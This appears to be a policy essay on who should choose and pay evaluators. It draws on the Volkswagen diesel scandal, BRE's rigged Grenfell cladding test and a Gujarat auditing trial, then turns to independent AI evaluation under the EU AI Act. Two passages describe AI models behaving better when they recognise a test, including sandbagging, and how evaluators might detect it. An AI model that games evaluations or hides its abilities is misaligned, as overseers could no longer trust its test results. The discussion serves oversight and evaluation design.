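The Passat followed the same speeds on the same kind of rollers but emitted five times as much when it started warm. TNO's 2016 figures include cold and warm starts for eleven models. Four of these, the three in the table and the Passat CC, emitted about twice as much or more from a warm start, and all four came from the Volkswagen group. Among the other seven, the largest increase was 37 percent, in a Mazda.

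TNO could not have singled out Volkswagen on the road results alone. Dijksma (2016), Mansveld's successor, told parliament that six of the 35 cars were Volkswagen diesels and that at least five of those had the banned software, yet they emitted about as much NOx as other makes. At most one of the six lacked the software, so at least one of the two 2011 Passats TNO tested must have had it.

The warm-start results were a better clue to cheating, but not proof, because TNO had tested only one or two cars of each model and a warm start can affect an engine for other reasons. Still, the Parliament's inquiry later listed higher emissions after a warm start among the signs of a strategy for defeating the test. TNO had this evidence about a Volkswagen almost four years before the scandal, but treated the effect mainly as an obstacle to estimating cold-start pollution. This was understandable, since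 the team's task was to supply average emissions for air quality models, and its work did give those models realistic figures.

### Why TNO withheld the names

Until 2016, TNO published its results without identifying makes and models. Kadijk and colleagues say it did so out of care for the interests of the various "stakeholders". They also warn that models cannot be compared fairly using results from one or two cars, which may reflect the condition of those cars or the weather that day.

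TNO named the cars on 9 March 2016, almost six months after the scandal broke, and a report on vans followed in May. Dijksma told parliament that TNO had drawn up the car report because the press and others had asked for figures that could be traced to manufacturers. The ministry also wanted the names published. TNO included every diesel car from the programme, whether its results were good or bad, and explained the limits of each test. These precautions largely answer the objection that a single result might mislead, so TNO could have named the cars years earlier.

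Although the general finding was public, secrecy prevented car buyers from avoiding the worst models and outside experts from seeing that the largest warm-start increases all came from one group. The manufacturers could see their own results and comment on them before publication. The secrecy benefited the companies whose products TNO tested, even though its client was a public body.

### Three cars in California

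The study that led to Volkswagen's exposure was much smaller. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesels could be clean, using cars sold in America, where the limit was about half the European one. It paid West Virginia University roughly $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The researchers rented two cars and got a third from a private owner, so they needed no manufacturer's permission.

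In the spring of 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco with portable equipment. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one car exceeded the American NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third generally met the limit, except on a hilly route. They too withheld the cars' names, calling them A, B and C. Car A was a Volkswagen Jetta, B was a Volkswagen Passat and C was a BMW.

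Withholding names therefore cannot explain why the American study had consequences and TNO's did not. A regulator's involvement probably mattered more. The researchers had tested the two Volkswagens in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, where both passed easily. The board could compare the low emissions measured in its own laboratory with the high emissions measured on the road, and it had the power to investigate the difference.

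Even so, the study did not prove fraud. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of using a defeat device. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the board that they had used a defeat device. The first formal notice of violation followed on 18 September, sixteen months after the study. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide might be affected.

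### Why European measurements did not lead to enforcement

TNO could measure excess emissions by driving a car on the road with portable equipment. Proving deliberate cheating is harder because someone has to establish why the emission controls behave differently on the road than in the laboratory. Mansveld noted that manufacturers encrypt the relevant software, and that TNO was not looking for fraud and had not found any. Kadijk and colleagues also warned that their tests were unsuitable for proving fraud. Even with proof, TNO could not have ordered a recall or withdrawn a car's approval.

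Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that no European or national authority searched for defeat devices before September 2015, although they could have. Most experts and officials blamed the gap on an outdated test. This explanation was partly true, and it made it easy to stop looking for other causes. The European Commission's own research centre had discussed suspicious results with Commission departments in 2008 and 2010, and officials described one case as "hard cycle beating". The Commission did not follow this up and later said it had lacked clear evidence. The inquiry rejected that excuse because "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

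The approval system made inaction easier. A manufacturer could choose which country approved its car, and the approval was valid throughout the EU. Only the authority that had granted an approval could effectively withdraw it. The responsible authority for Volkswagen was German, so the Dutch ministry could only complain. Manufacturers also chose and paid the technical services that carried out tests, often in the manufacturers' own laboratories. In the United States, a single agency set the standards, approved the cars and was responsible for air quality. ICCT (2015) reported that the American regulator ran confirmatory tests on about 15 percent of vehicles, while in Europe only some countries tested cars already in use, and those tests had no legal consequences.

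By March 2017, when the inquiry reported, EU countries had not penalized carmakers over the affair or withdrawn any approvals. The US government had sued Volkswagen in January 2016, with potential fines estimated at up to $46 billion.

TNO's measurements helped to change the rules. The Dutch government used them to argue for a compulsory road test. EU countries approved the test procedure in May 2015, before the scandal, and the test applied to new models from September 2017. Several governments had pressed for lenient limits, and a new Euro 6 car could at first emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, more than twice the laboratory limit.

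### Systems that behave differently under test

If an AI model behaves better when it can tell that someone is evaluating it, an evaluator who sees only the official test would not learn how it behaves in ordinary use. The score could still be accurate for the test itself, just as 34 milligrams was a correct measurement of the Mercedes in the laboratory.

TNO's warm-start results suggest a remedy that needs only black-box access. The evaluator keeps the task the same and changes a detail that should not matter, for example by presenting a request once as a recognisable benchmark question and once as part of an ordinary day's work. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in the first setting and helps in the second, the evaluator has found a discrepancy without needing to know its cause. The European Commission gave similar advice for cars in 2017, telling authorities to vary the standard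 test in ways that manufacturers could not predict. Full access to the engine software would not easily have replaced such tests. Experts told the Parliament's inquiry that the software was too complex for inspectors to find a defeat device by reading it.

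## The Building Research Establishment and the effect of who pays the tester

European carmakers chose and paid the technical services that tested their cars. British makers of cladding and insulation had a similar relationship with the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the country's leading fire laboratory. The government founded BRE in 1921 to study and test building methods and materials, and privatised it in 1997. BRE continued to advise ministers under contract, but it also sold fire tests to manufacturers who needed a good result to sell their products.

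On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) draws on internal emails, delivery notes, 312 days of hearings and recordings from a BRE tester's head-mounted camera. Outsiders can therefore see far more of BRE's tests than of most laboratory work.

The inquiry found that the fire spread so fast mainly because of the tower's aluminium panels, which had a polyethylene core. The foam insulation behind them also contributed. Most of this insulation was Celotex's RS5000. BRE had tested a wall containing RS5000 three years before the fire.

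### How Celotex passed the fire test

Celotex's foam burns, so official guidance allowed it on buildings over 18 metres only as part of a complete wall that had passed a large fire test. Celotex calculated that between August 2012 and January 2013 it lost the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation because it had no such test result.

For the test, the client builds a section of wall several metres high on a rig in BRE's burn hall, and BRE lights a fire at the bottom. The wall fails if sensors at a set height record more than 600°C. The result applies only to the tested combination of panels, insulation, gaps and fire barriers, because a foam that survives behind thick cement panels may burn fiercely behind thin aluminium ones.

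Celotex knew this. In November 2013 Jonathan Roper, the recent business graduate who ran the project, wrote to his manager that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels". Celotex went ahead anyway and tested two walls in 2014.

| | 14 February | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | 100 mm of Celotex foam | The same |
| Outer panels | 8 mm fibre cement | 12 mm fibre cement, with two bands of 8 mm |
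| Extra fireproof boards behind the panels | None | 6 mm magnesium oxide, behind both 8 mm bands |
| Result | Stopped after 26 minutes, when flames rose above the rig | Passed |

The two bands of fireproof boards were at the height of the critical sensors and at the top of the rig, where they would help most. The thinner panels over them kept the wall's surface nearly level. Nobody would put such boards there in a real building, and Roper admitted to the inquiry that Celotex had designed the rig to pass.

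### What BRE's staff knew, and what they left out

The manager of BRE's burn hall ran both tests. After the February failure he told Celotex that he had "seen worse", and the inquiry found that he went on to discuss changes to the rig with Roper. He denied knowing about the extra boards in May. The inquiry did not believe him, for several reasons:

- He had signed for the 8 mm panels, which had no obvious purpose except to cover the boards. They were ruby red, so they stood out from the rest of the wall.
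- Two Celotex employees remembered discussing the boards with him.
- The man who built the rig said that nobody had tried to hide them.
- Celotex had the boards delivered to BRE, and later asked the manager to make sure someone photographed that part of the rig.
- During the test, his head camera recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time".

BRE could not produce the delivery note for the boards. The inquiry concluded that Celotex could not have acted so openly unless the manager knew.

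Ordinary checks would have revealed the boards even if he had not known about them. BRE's procedures required staff to compare the rig with the drawings, but BRE only had drawings for the February rig. It also had forms for recording the components, but the manager said staff did not normally use them. A senior colleague told the inquiry that nobody had trained the burn hall staff to read architectural drawings. The rig stood for 17 days after the test with its red bands visible.

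The manager left the boards out of the draft report. Celotex noticed, decided not to correct him, and asked BRE to remove a photograph that showed the boards. BRE kept the photograph, and Celotex did not ask again in case BRE looked more closely and corrected the text. Two senior BRE colleagues reviewed the report, and neither asked about the white layer in the photograph. BRE issued the report on 1 August 2014.

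Three days later BRE issued a shorter classification report, which confirmed the pass. It had the same incomplete list of components and no photographs, so even a careful reader could not have spotted the omission. BRE had printed a notice on the report requiring clients to distribute it whole, but Celotex made an abridged version for customers.

Celotex renamed its existing foam RS5000 and advertised it as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". It added in smaller print that the result applied only to the wall as tested. That warning was useless, because a builder who followed the published list exactly would have built a wall that nobody had tested. Later in August, Celotex sent the abridged report to Harley, the company that installed Grenfell Tower's cladding.

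Fraunhofer's report on the German patient record at least disclosed what the review had left out. BRE's readers had no such warning.

### The inquiry's findings on commercial interest

BRE had treated other clients in similar ways. In 2004 one of its scientists advised Kingspan, Celotex's main competitor, on how best to meet the test criteria. In 2007 a wall containing Kingspan's insulation failed disastrously. BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after the fire beneath it went out, but agreed to state in the report only that the wall as a whole had failed. During a test in March 2014, the burn hall manager advised Kingspan on how to argue about the results.

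The inquiry blamed BRE's closeness to its clients and its need for money: "Scientific rigour and independence were sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability." The burn hall manager had received no training in impartiality, and his superiors had never discussed with him what counted as improper advice. The inquiry also criticised a senior BRE scientist who seemed more worried about BRE's standing than about public safety when, in July 2014, an industry group wanted to discuss combustible insulation on tall buildings.

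BRE argued that the design of the wall was entirely a matter for the client, and said so in every test report. This defence has some merit, since a manufacturer has to be able to test a new design. But the inquiry answered that BRE could still have recorded what the client had built. Nothing in the ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory standard prevented that.

BRE held accreditation throughout. The inquiry found that UKAS, the British accreditation body, had relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. UKAS could enforce its standards only by suspending or withdrawing accreditation. Accreditation is therefore weaker evidence of a laboratory's independence than it looks.

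BRE was probably lenient because its staff worked with the same few companies for years, wanted to help them, and had nobody to tell them where to stop. The usual explanation, that a tester fears losing the client to a rival, fits BRE badly because for many years no other British organisation could run the large fire test. A failed test could even bring in more money, since a client who tried again would pay again. The inquiry also found no evidence that the burn hall manager stood to gain personally. Staff at LNE, where bonuses depend on margins, could also come under pressure to be lenient without any client threatening to leave.

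### Poor work before privatisation

The inquiry dates BRE's poor work on external walls from 1991, six years before privatisation. That April, fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool that the government had paid to cover in plastic panels. BRE investigated and highlighted the lack of fire barriers behind the panels in its report, but never mentioned that the panels themselves could burn. The panels had a "Class 0" rating, which covers only a material's surface, and the investigators seem to have taken it to mean that the panels were non-combustible.

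No manufacturer was paying for this work, but the government had an interest in the answer because it was covering other blocks in the same way. An official's note records that the government's press office wanted to "play down the issue of the fire". However, the inquiry attributes BRE's omission to a basic error, not to pressure.

Some of BRE's work for the government after 1997 was no better. In 2001 it tested a wall with polyethylene-cored aluminium panels, the type later used at Grenfell, and they burned violently. BRE did not clearly warn the government about the panels, and the government did not publish the result. Officials also told BRE to provide only the services in its contracts and not to volunteer policy advice. The inquiry called research that BRE did for the government in 2015 "deeply flawed in almost every respect".

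A different payer would not have prevented BRE from misunderstanding a fire, because that was a failure of competence. Coaching a client and leaving components out of a report were failures of independence, and the clearest examples date from 2004 onwards, after BRE was privatised. This timing fits the theory that private payment made BRE worse. But the standard for the large fire test dates only from 2002, so nobody can compare how BRE ran the test before and after privatisation. Public bodies could be just as accommodating to manufacturers. Local Authority Building Control, whose members are local councils, issued certificates for both companies' insulation and adopted wording that the manufacturers had suggested.

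### What the government has done since

The British government has mostly changed the rules on which materials builders may use. It has banned panels with ordinary polyethylene cores from the outside of buildings of any height, and nearly all combustible materials from the external walls of buildings over 18 metres, so a manufacturer can no longer get foam onto the walls of these taller buildings by passing a cleverly designed test.

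The government has been more cautious about changing who does the testing. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also assess products and issue certificates. In February 2025 the government accepted the idea of the regulator but declined to let it test or certify products, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. The concern is reasonable, since a regulator that had certified a dangerous product would be reluctant to expose the mistake. But the government instead proposed stricter supervision of laboratories and certifiers, which leaves manufacturers paying for their own tests.

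### A trial in Gujarat

BRE's history cannot show what would have happened if someone else had paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that comes much closer. Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times and measures its air and water pollution. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

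The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the result.
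3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under both systems. The last two rows below show results for airborne particles. An honest auditor would have no reason to record so many particle values just under the limit.

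| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

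Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

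The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them stayed above the limit. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was only slightly over.

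### Why the trial cannot isolate payment

Every plant in the new system got the whole package of changes, so the trial measures their combined effect and cannot isolate the effect of paying auditors from the pool. The fee also nearly doubled, so even the change in payment combined a new payer with a higher fee.

To separate the effects of the four parts fully, the researchers would have had to test every combination, which means 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 groups. Each would have had about 30 plants, too few plants per group to give reliable answers. Some combinations would also make little sense. For example, if the pool paid but plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

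Two comparisons suggest that checking auditors' work mattered, though neither was randomised. When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a college had checked another of their clients. Higher pay alone probably would have done little, since an unchecked auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent the readings.

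The repeat checks would also have helped more at BRE than the rest of the package. Payment from a pool would have made BRE's staff less keen to please Celotex, but Celotex could still have designed the rig, and the staff would still have been poorly trained. If a second laboratory had built the wall from BRE's published list of components, the wall would have had no fireproof boards and might well have failed. The laboratory would then have had to find out why.

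### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators

*Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reports that by August 2026 state and federal lawmakers in the US were proposing outside auditors for advanced AI. The proposals differ most on who should choose the auditor and who should pay.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would be buying. Competition might produce better methods than a ministry could, but licensing did not make auditors reliable in Gujarat. The state set minimum qualifications, renewed each team's certificate every two years, stopped firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and could disbar auditors who cheated. Auditors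 still falsely cleared 29 percent of readings, because the plants chose them and hardly anyone checked their work. Licensing for AI regulators would need to include frequent repeat tests to check their work.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also objects to developers picking their own auditors, and would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money, which gives it a better incentive to judge accurately than an auditor's fee does. This should work well for ordinary harms, such as a faulty medical answer. It works less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns and has little reason to worry about damage beyond that.

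Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is closest to the Gujarat scheme. The plan is for frontier AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, since charitable money for outside evaluation is unpredictable and too small. Combined with the other parts of the Gujarat trial, such a fund could work as follows:

1. Every developer of frontier models pays a compulsory levy, perhaps based on the computing power it uses for training.
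2. The fund decides what an evaluation must cover and sets a fee that pays for doing it properly.
3. For each new model, the fund draws an evaluator by lot from those with the right skills and no ties to the developer.
4. A second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the tests.
5. The fund stops using evaluators who repeatedly miss faults that others find.

Suppose one evaluation costs $2 million and the repeat tests add a fifth. Evaluating ten models a year would then cost $24 million, more than twice CAISI's basic annual budget but not much for the companies involved. The second step matters as much as the money, because the developer would no longer choose the scope. Celotex had that choice at BRE, as gematik did with Fraunhofer.

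### What stands in the way

Assigning an evaluator achieves nothing if the developer can refuse it access. An evaluator that tests a system without permission risks losing its account or facing legal threats, according to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity, but about 30 percent of plants still filed none in a given year. A lottery for AI evaluators would need a law that obliged developers to accept the evaluator they were assigned, or at least a government that refused to buy from those who didn't.

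There are also very few qualified evaluators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists just six private organisations that did this work: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. If the fund needed a team that understood biology and had done no recent work for the developer, it might have to exclude two of the six for lacking that expertise and two more for having advised the company. With only two left in the lottery, the developer could easily guess which one would be chosen, and the two would always be checking each other's work.

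Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the list further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, so excluding them all might leave too few auditors. It proposes public registers of interests, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on selling other services to a company under audit. If the shortage of experts makes an exception necessary, the auditor should justify it publicly. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly asks evaluators to publish how they were selected and what relationships they have with the developer. Evaluators could start disclosing this now with little effort, but disclosure only warns readers about a conflict without removing it.

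A lottery would also waste some of the evaluators' knowledge, because a team may spend months learning how a developer's systems work and building tools to test them. Duflo and colleagues recognise a similar problem in financial auditing and suggest that assignments there might last longer than a year. For AI, two or three years might be sensible. But that would also give the evaluator's staff time to get to know the developer's, and BRE's experience shows the risk of such familiarity.

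The small number of developers causes a different problem. No single plant in Gujarat mattered much to the auditors or to the pool. A fund with five contributors might get a third of its money from one of them, and if the levy were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for flattering credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A compulsory levy would prevent threats to leave, though the companies would still want seats on the fund's board. At FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, public members of the board must outnumber those from industry, but critics worry that public members can come to share the industry's view. A fund also can't stop evaluators from hoping to work for one of the five developers later, as some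 may.

Repeat checks are also harder for AI. The dust in a chimney is a physical quantity, so a college could measure it again and show that the auditor was wrong. Two red teams may get different results because one had a better idea. If the fund paid a bonus for agreement, as in Gujarat, it would punish a team for finding something the other had missed. Rewarding confirmed faults would work better. An attack that gets past a model's safeguards is easy to verify, because anyone with access to the same version can run it again. The first team would lose credit if a second team, with the same time and access, found a serious fault that the first had missed.

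Applied research institutes could be most useful as a second team that repeats other evaluators' tests. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the readings were not allowed to audit plants of this size, so they had no future business to protect. A fund could similarly pay a measurement institute such as LNE a fixed fee to repeat tests, on condition that it accepts no work from AI developers. TNO and several Fraunhofer institutes would be ineligible as long as they build their own language models. The others would need to hire people who can attack a model as well as measure it, and the fund would have to pay enough to keep those people.

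## What EU law lets outside evaluators do

If a fund picked an evaluator by lot, the evaluator would still need the developer to grant it access. The EU AI Act gives outside evaluators four possible roles, but only one carries the legal power to inspect a frontier model.

| Role | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body for high-risk systems | The system's maker | The maker | Documents and data, and the trained model as a last resort | The body must keep what it learns confidential |
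| Testing support structure (Article 84) | The Commission | Not settled in Article 84 | Whatever the authority that orders the test can obtain | Not settled in Article 84 |
| Expert appointed by the Commission (Article 92) | The Commission | The Commission | Up to weights and internal states | The expert owes confidentiality, so the Commission decides |
| External evaluator under the Code of Practice | The developer | Normally the developer | Mostly a matter of contract | Mostly a matter of contract |

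### Notified bodies for high-risk systems

A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to check products against EU law before sale. Under *Article 28* of the EU AI Act, an authority in each state assesses, designates and monitors these bodies. The maker of an AI system chooses and pays the body that checks the system, as European carmakers chose and paid the technical services that tested their diesel cars.

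Only "high-risk" systems can need such a check, and most of those don't. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, set out which procedure applies to which system:

- For AI used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and most other uses on the Act's list, the maker checks its own system.
- For biometric systems such as face recognition, the maker may check its own system if it fully applies official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
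- For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the maker follows the procedure that already exists for the product, and the Act's requirements become part of it.
- For AI in vehicles, no assessment against the Act's requirements currently applies.

A frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system, so no notified body has to examine it. If a bank or hospital builds a high-risk system on top of one, the assessment concerns that system.

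The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late and national assessment arrangements were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The standards organisations missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management.

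These delays make certification an uncertain source of work for an institute. Every maker of a biometric system needs a notified body until the standards exist. After that, a maker that follows the standards fully can check its own system, so some of the demand for notified bodies may disappear.

Two commercial certifiers, DEKRA and BSI (2026), have obtained accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess biometric AI, though BSI's is temporary. A member state must still designate them as notified bodies, which would put them on the public list that the Commission has to keep under *Article 35* of the AI Act. Neither company's announcement mentions a designation, and no notified body appears to have been confirmed under the Act so far.

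### An institute that also sells advice

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets stricter independence rules than ISO/IEC 17025, which mainly requires a laboratory to manage its conflicts of interest. A notified body must be independent of the system's maker, the maker's competitors, and any other company with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy.

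Suppose an institute earns €300,000 a year from advising AI companies, and a maker of face recognition software asks it for a certificate. The answer depends on whom it has advised, and about what:

1. The institute helped to improve the same software. It cannot assess it, because it would be judging its own work.
2. It advised the same company on an unrelated customer service chatbot. It had no part in a high-risk system, but it would have to show that it is independent of a company that pays it for something else. The larger the contract, the harder that becomes.
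3. It advised only a competitor. It still has a problem, because it must be independent of competitors too.

Moving the consultants to another department would probably not be enough, because the rules cover the whole body and its top managers. Fraunhofer's institutes are not separate legal entities, so on a strict reading, advice from any of the 75 could count against the others. A separate company for assessments is safer. LNE already has one for medical devices, GMED, although GMED would need to show that LNE's income from advice doesn't influence its decisions.

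For an institute that wants to certify high-risk AI systems, consulting is a bigger obstacle than building a language model. GPT-NL, which TNO is helping to develop, is not a high-risk system unless someone builds it into one, so TNO could probably still certify fingerprint scanners.

Article 31 also requires a notified body's staff to keep what they learn secret from everyone except the authorities that supervise them, unless the law requires disclosure. A notified body can therefore refuse a certificate but normally can't tell the public why.

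### Testing for public authorities

Article 84 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". The structure's tasks come from general EU product law and include developing new methods and testing products for the authorities that police the market. It must also give independent technical advice to those authorities, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

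This role suits an applied research institute best of the four, because the client is an authority with no product to sell. But the Commission appears not to have designated anyone yet, and designation alone would not bring in work. LNE stopped testing toys for the French authorities partly because they ordered so few tests. An institute that hired AI evaluators for this role would need a guaranteed minimum income from it.

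The EU already subsidises testing and experimentation facilities for AI in manufacturing, health care, agriculture and cities, and LNE takes part in them. Companies use these facilities to test and improve their products at a reduced price. This helps small firms, but the company remains the client. It decides what to test and does not have to publish a bad result.

### The Commission's power to examine a model

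Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", meaning serious harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU.

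The power took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion that refused access would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

The Act itself describes access only as "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the connection through which other software sends questions to a model, so a developer could have argued that black-box access was usually enough. The Commission published draft rules in March 2026 that closed off much of this argument, and adopted the final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations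 and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can now ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the servers on which the model runs
- the model's internal state while it works on an answer, which evaluators may inspect and change
- any access that the developer's own employees have.

Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not justify demanding a model's weights to check paperwork. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

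The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. This would help keep test questions secret, because disobeying an order is riskier for the developer than breaking a confidentiality clause.

### Who can serve as the Commission's expert

The Commission can choose experts through a public call and keep a standing list of them. It can also appoint experts directly from its scientific panel, or hire evaluators through public procurement. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto, so it cannot choose a lenient evaluator as factories in Gujarat could.

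In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft's access rules but considered its independence rules too weak. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Unlike the draft, the final version requires experts to declare their interests. It also allows the Commission to dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. But it does not include Uuk's proposed 12-month ban on taking a job with a developer after an evaluation. An expert who hopes for such a job has a reason to evaluate the developer leniently, which a declaration of past interests would not reveal.

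The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission does not have to reject an expert on these grounds. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk accepts that AI has too few qualified people to apply such strict rules at first, and suggests disregarding past ties until August 2028.

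TNO faces a more basic difficulty, because an expert must be independent of every provider. Under the Act, any organisation that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is a "provider", even a public body, so TNO becomes a provider if it sells licences for GPT-NL under its own name. Fraunhofer's part in Soofi S raises a similar question. LNE would have a better case, though the Commission would have to consider its contracts with AI companies such as Median.

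### Access before release

Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but the law supports this less strongly than Stan suggests. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception.

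The implementing rules let the Commission block a model from the market in an emergency if the developer appears to have broken the Act. The Commission might therefore act against a model that is on sale in America but not yet in Europe. But this power does not include a routine right to test every new model before anyone can use it. Without that right, European evaluators could examine a model far more thoroughly than South Korea's AI Safety Institute can, but would often have to wait just as long to do so.

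### The case for deep access

A black-box test cannot always show whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. If a model solves 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the others may be too hard for it, or it may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator with access to the weights can train a copy of the model on a few solved examples. If the copy then solves 70 percent of new tasks, the original model probably already had the ability, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught the copy that much.

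Uuk supports this argument by citing METR, a nonprofit that evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

Uuk also asked the Commission to guarantee access to models with and without their safeguards. The final rules do not mention a version without safeguards, but if a developer's employees can use one, the Commission can ask for the same access.

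Evaluators with access to a model's weights would still need behavioural tests like TNO's warm starts, because weights are even harder to interpret than a car's engine software. They would also need a lot of computing power to run the model, so a small institute might have to use the developer's machines.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have a strong security objection to giving evaluators a closed model's weights, since doing so could increase the danger that the evaluation is meant to reduce. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Each organisation that holds the weights is another target for thieves, and a research institute's network may be easier to break into than a large AI company's.

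The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing it, and the expert must maintain them throughout, but the rules set no minimum standard. The power to switch off logging can also make theft harder to detect, because companies use their logs to notice it. A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to work on isolated servers at the developer's site. The developer could monitor large file transfers out of those servers without recording the evaluators' questions. The rules permit this because they allow a ban on logging only as far as the evaluation requires.

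The objection about trade secrets is weaker. Medicines regulators and tax inspectors routinely see valuable secrets, and the Commission's experts must promise confidentiality. An expert who has seen a developer's valuable source code or training methods might later work for a competitor. Uuk proposes a ban on doing so soon afterwards, which developers might reasonably support because it would protect them as well as the public.

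### Who gets to see the results

The same duty of confidentiality can keep evaluation results from the public. Uuk pointed out that the draft did not provide for publishing them, and the final rules do not either. An institute that found a dangerous fault would report it to the Commission, which would decide what to disclose.

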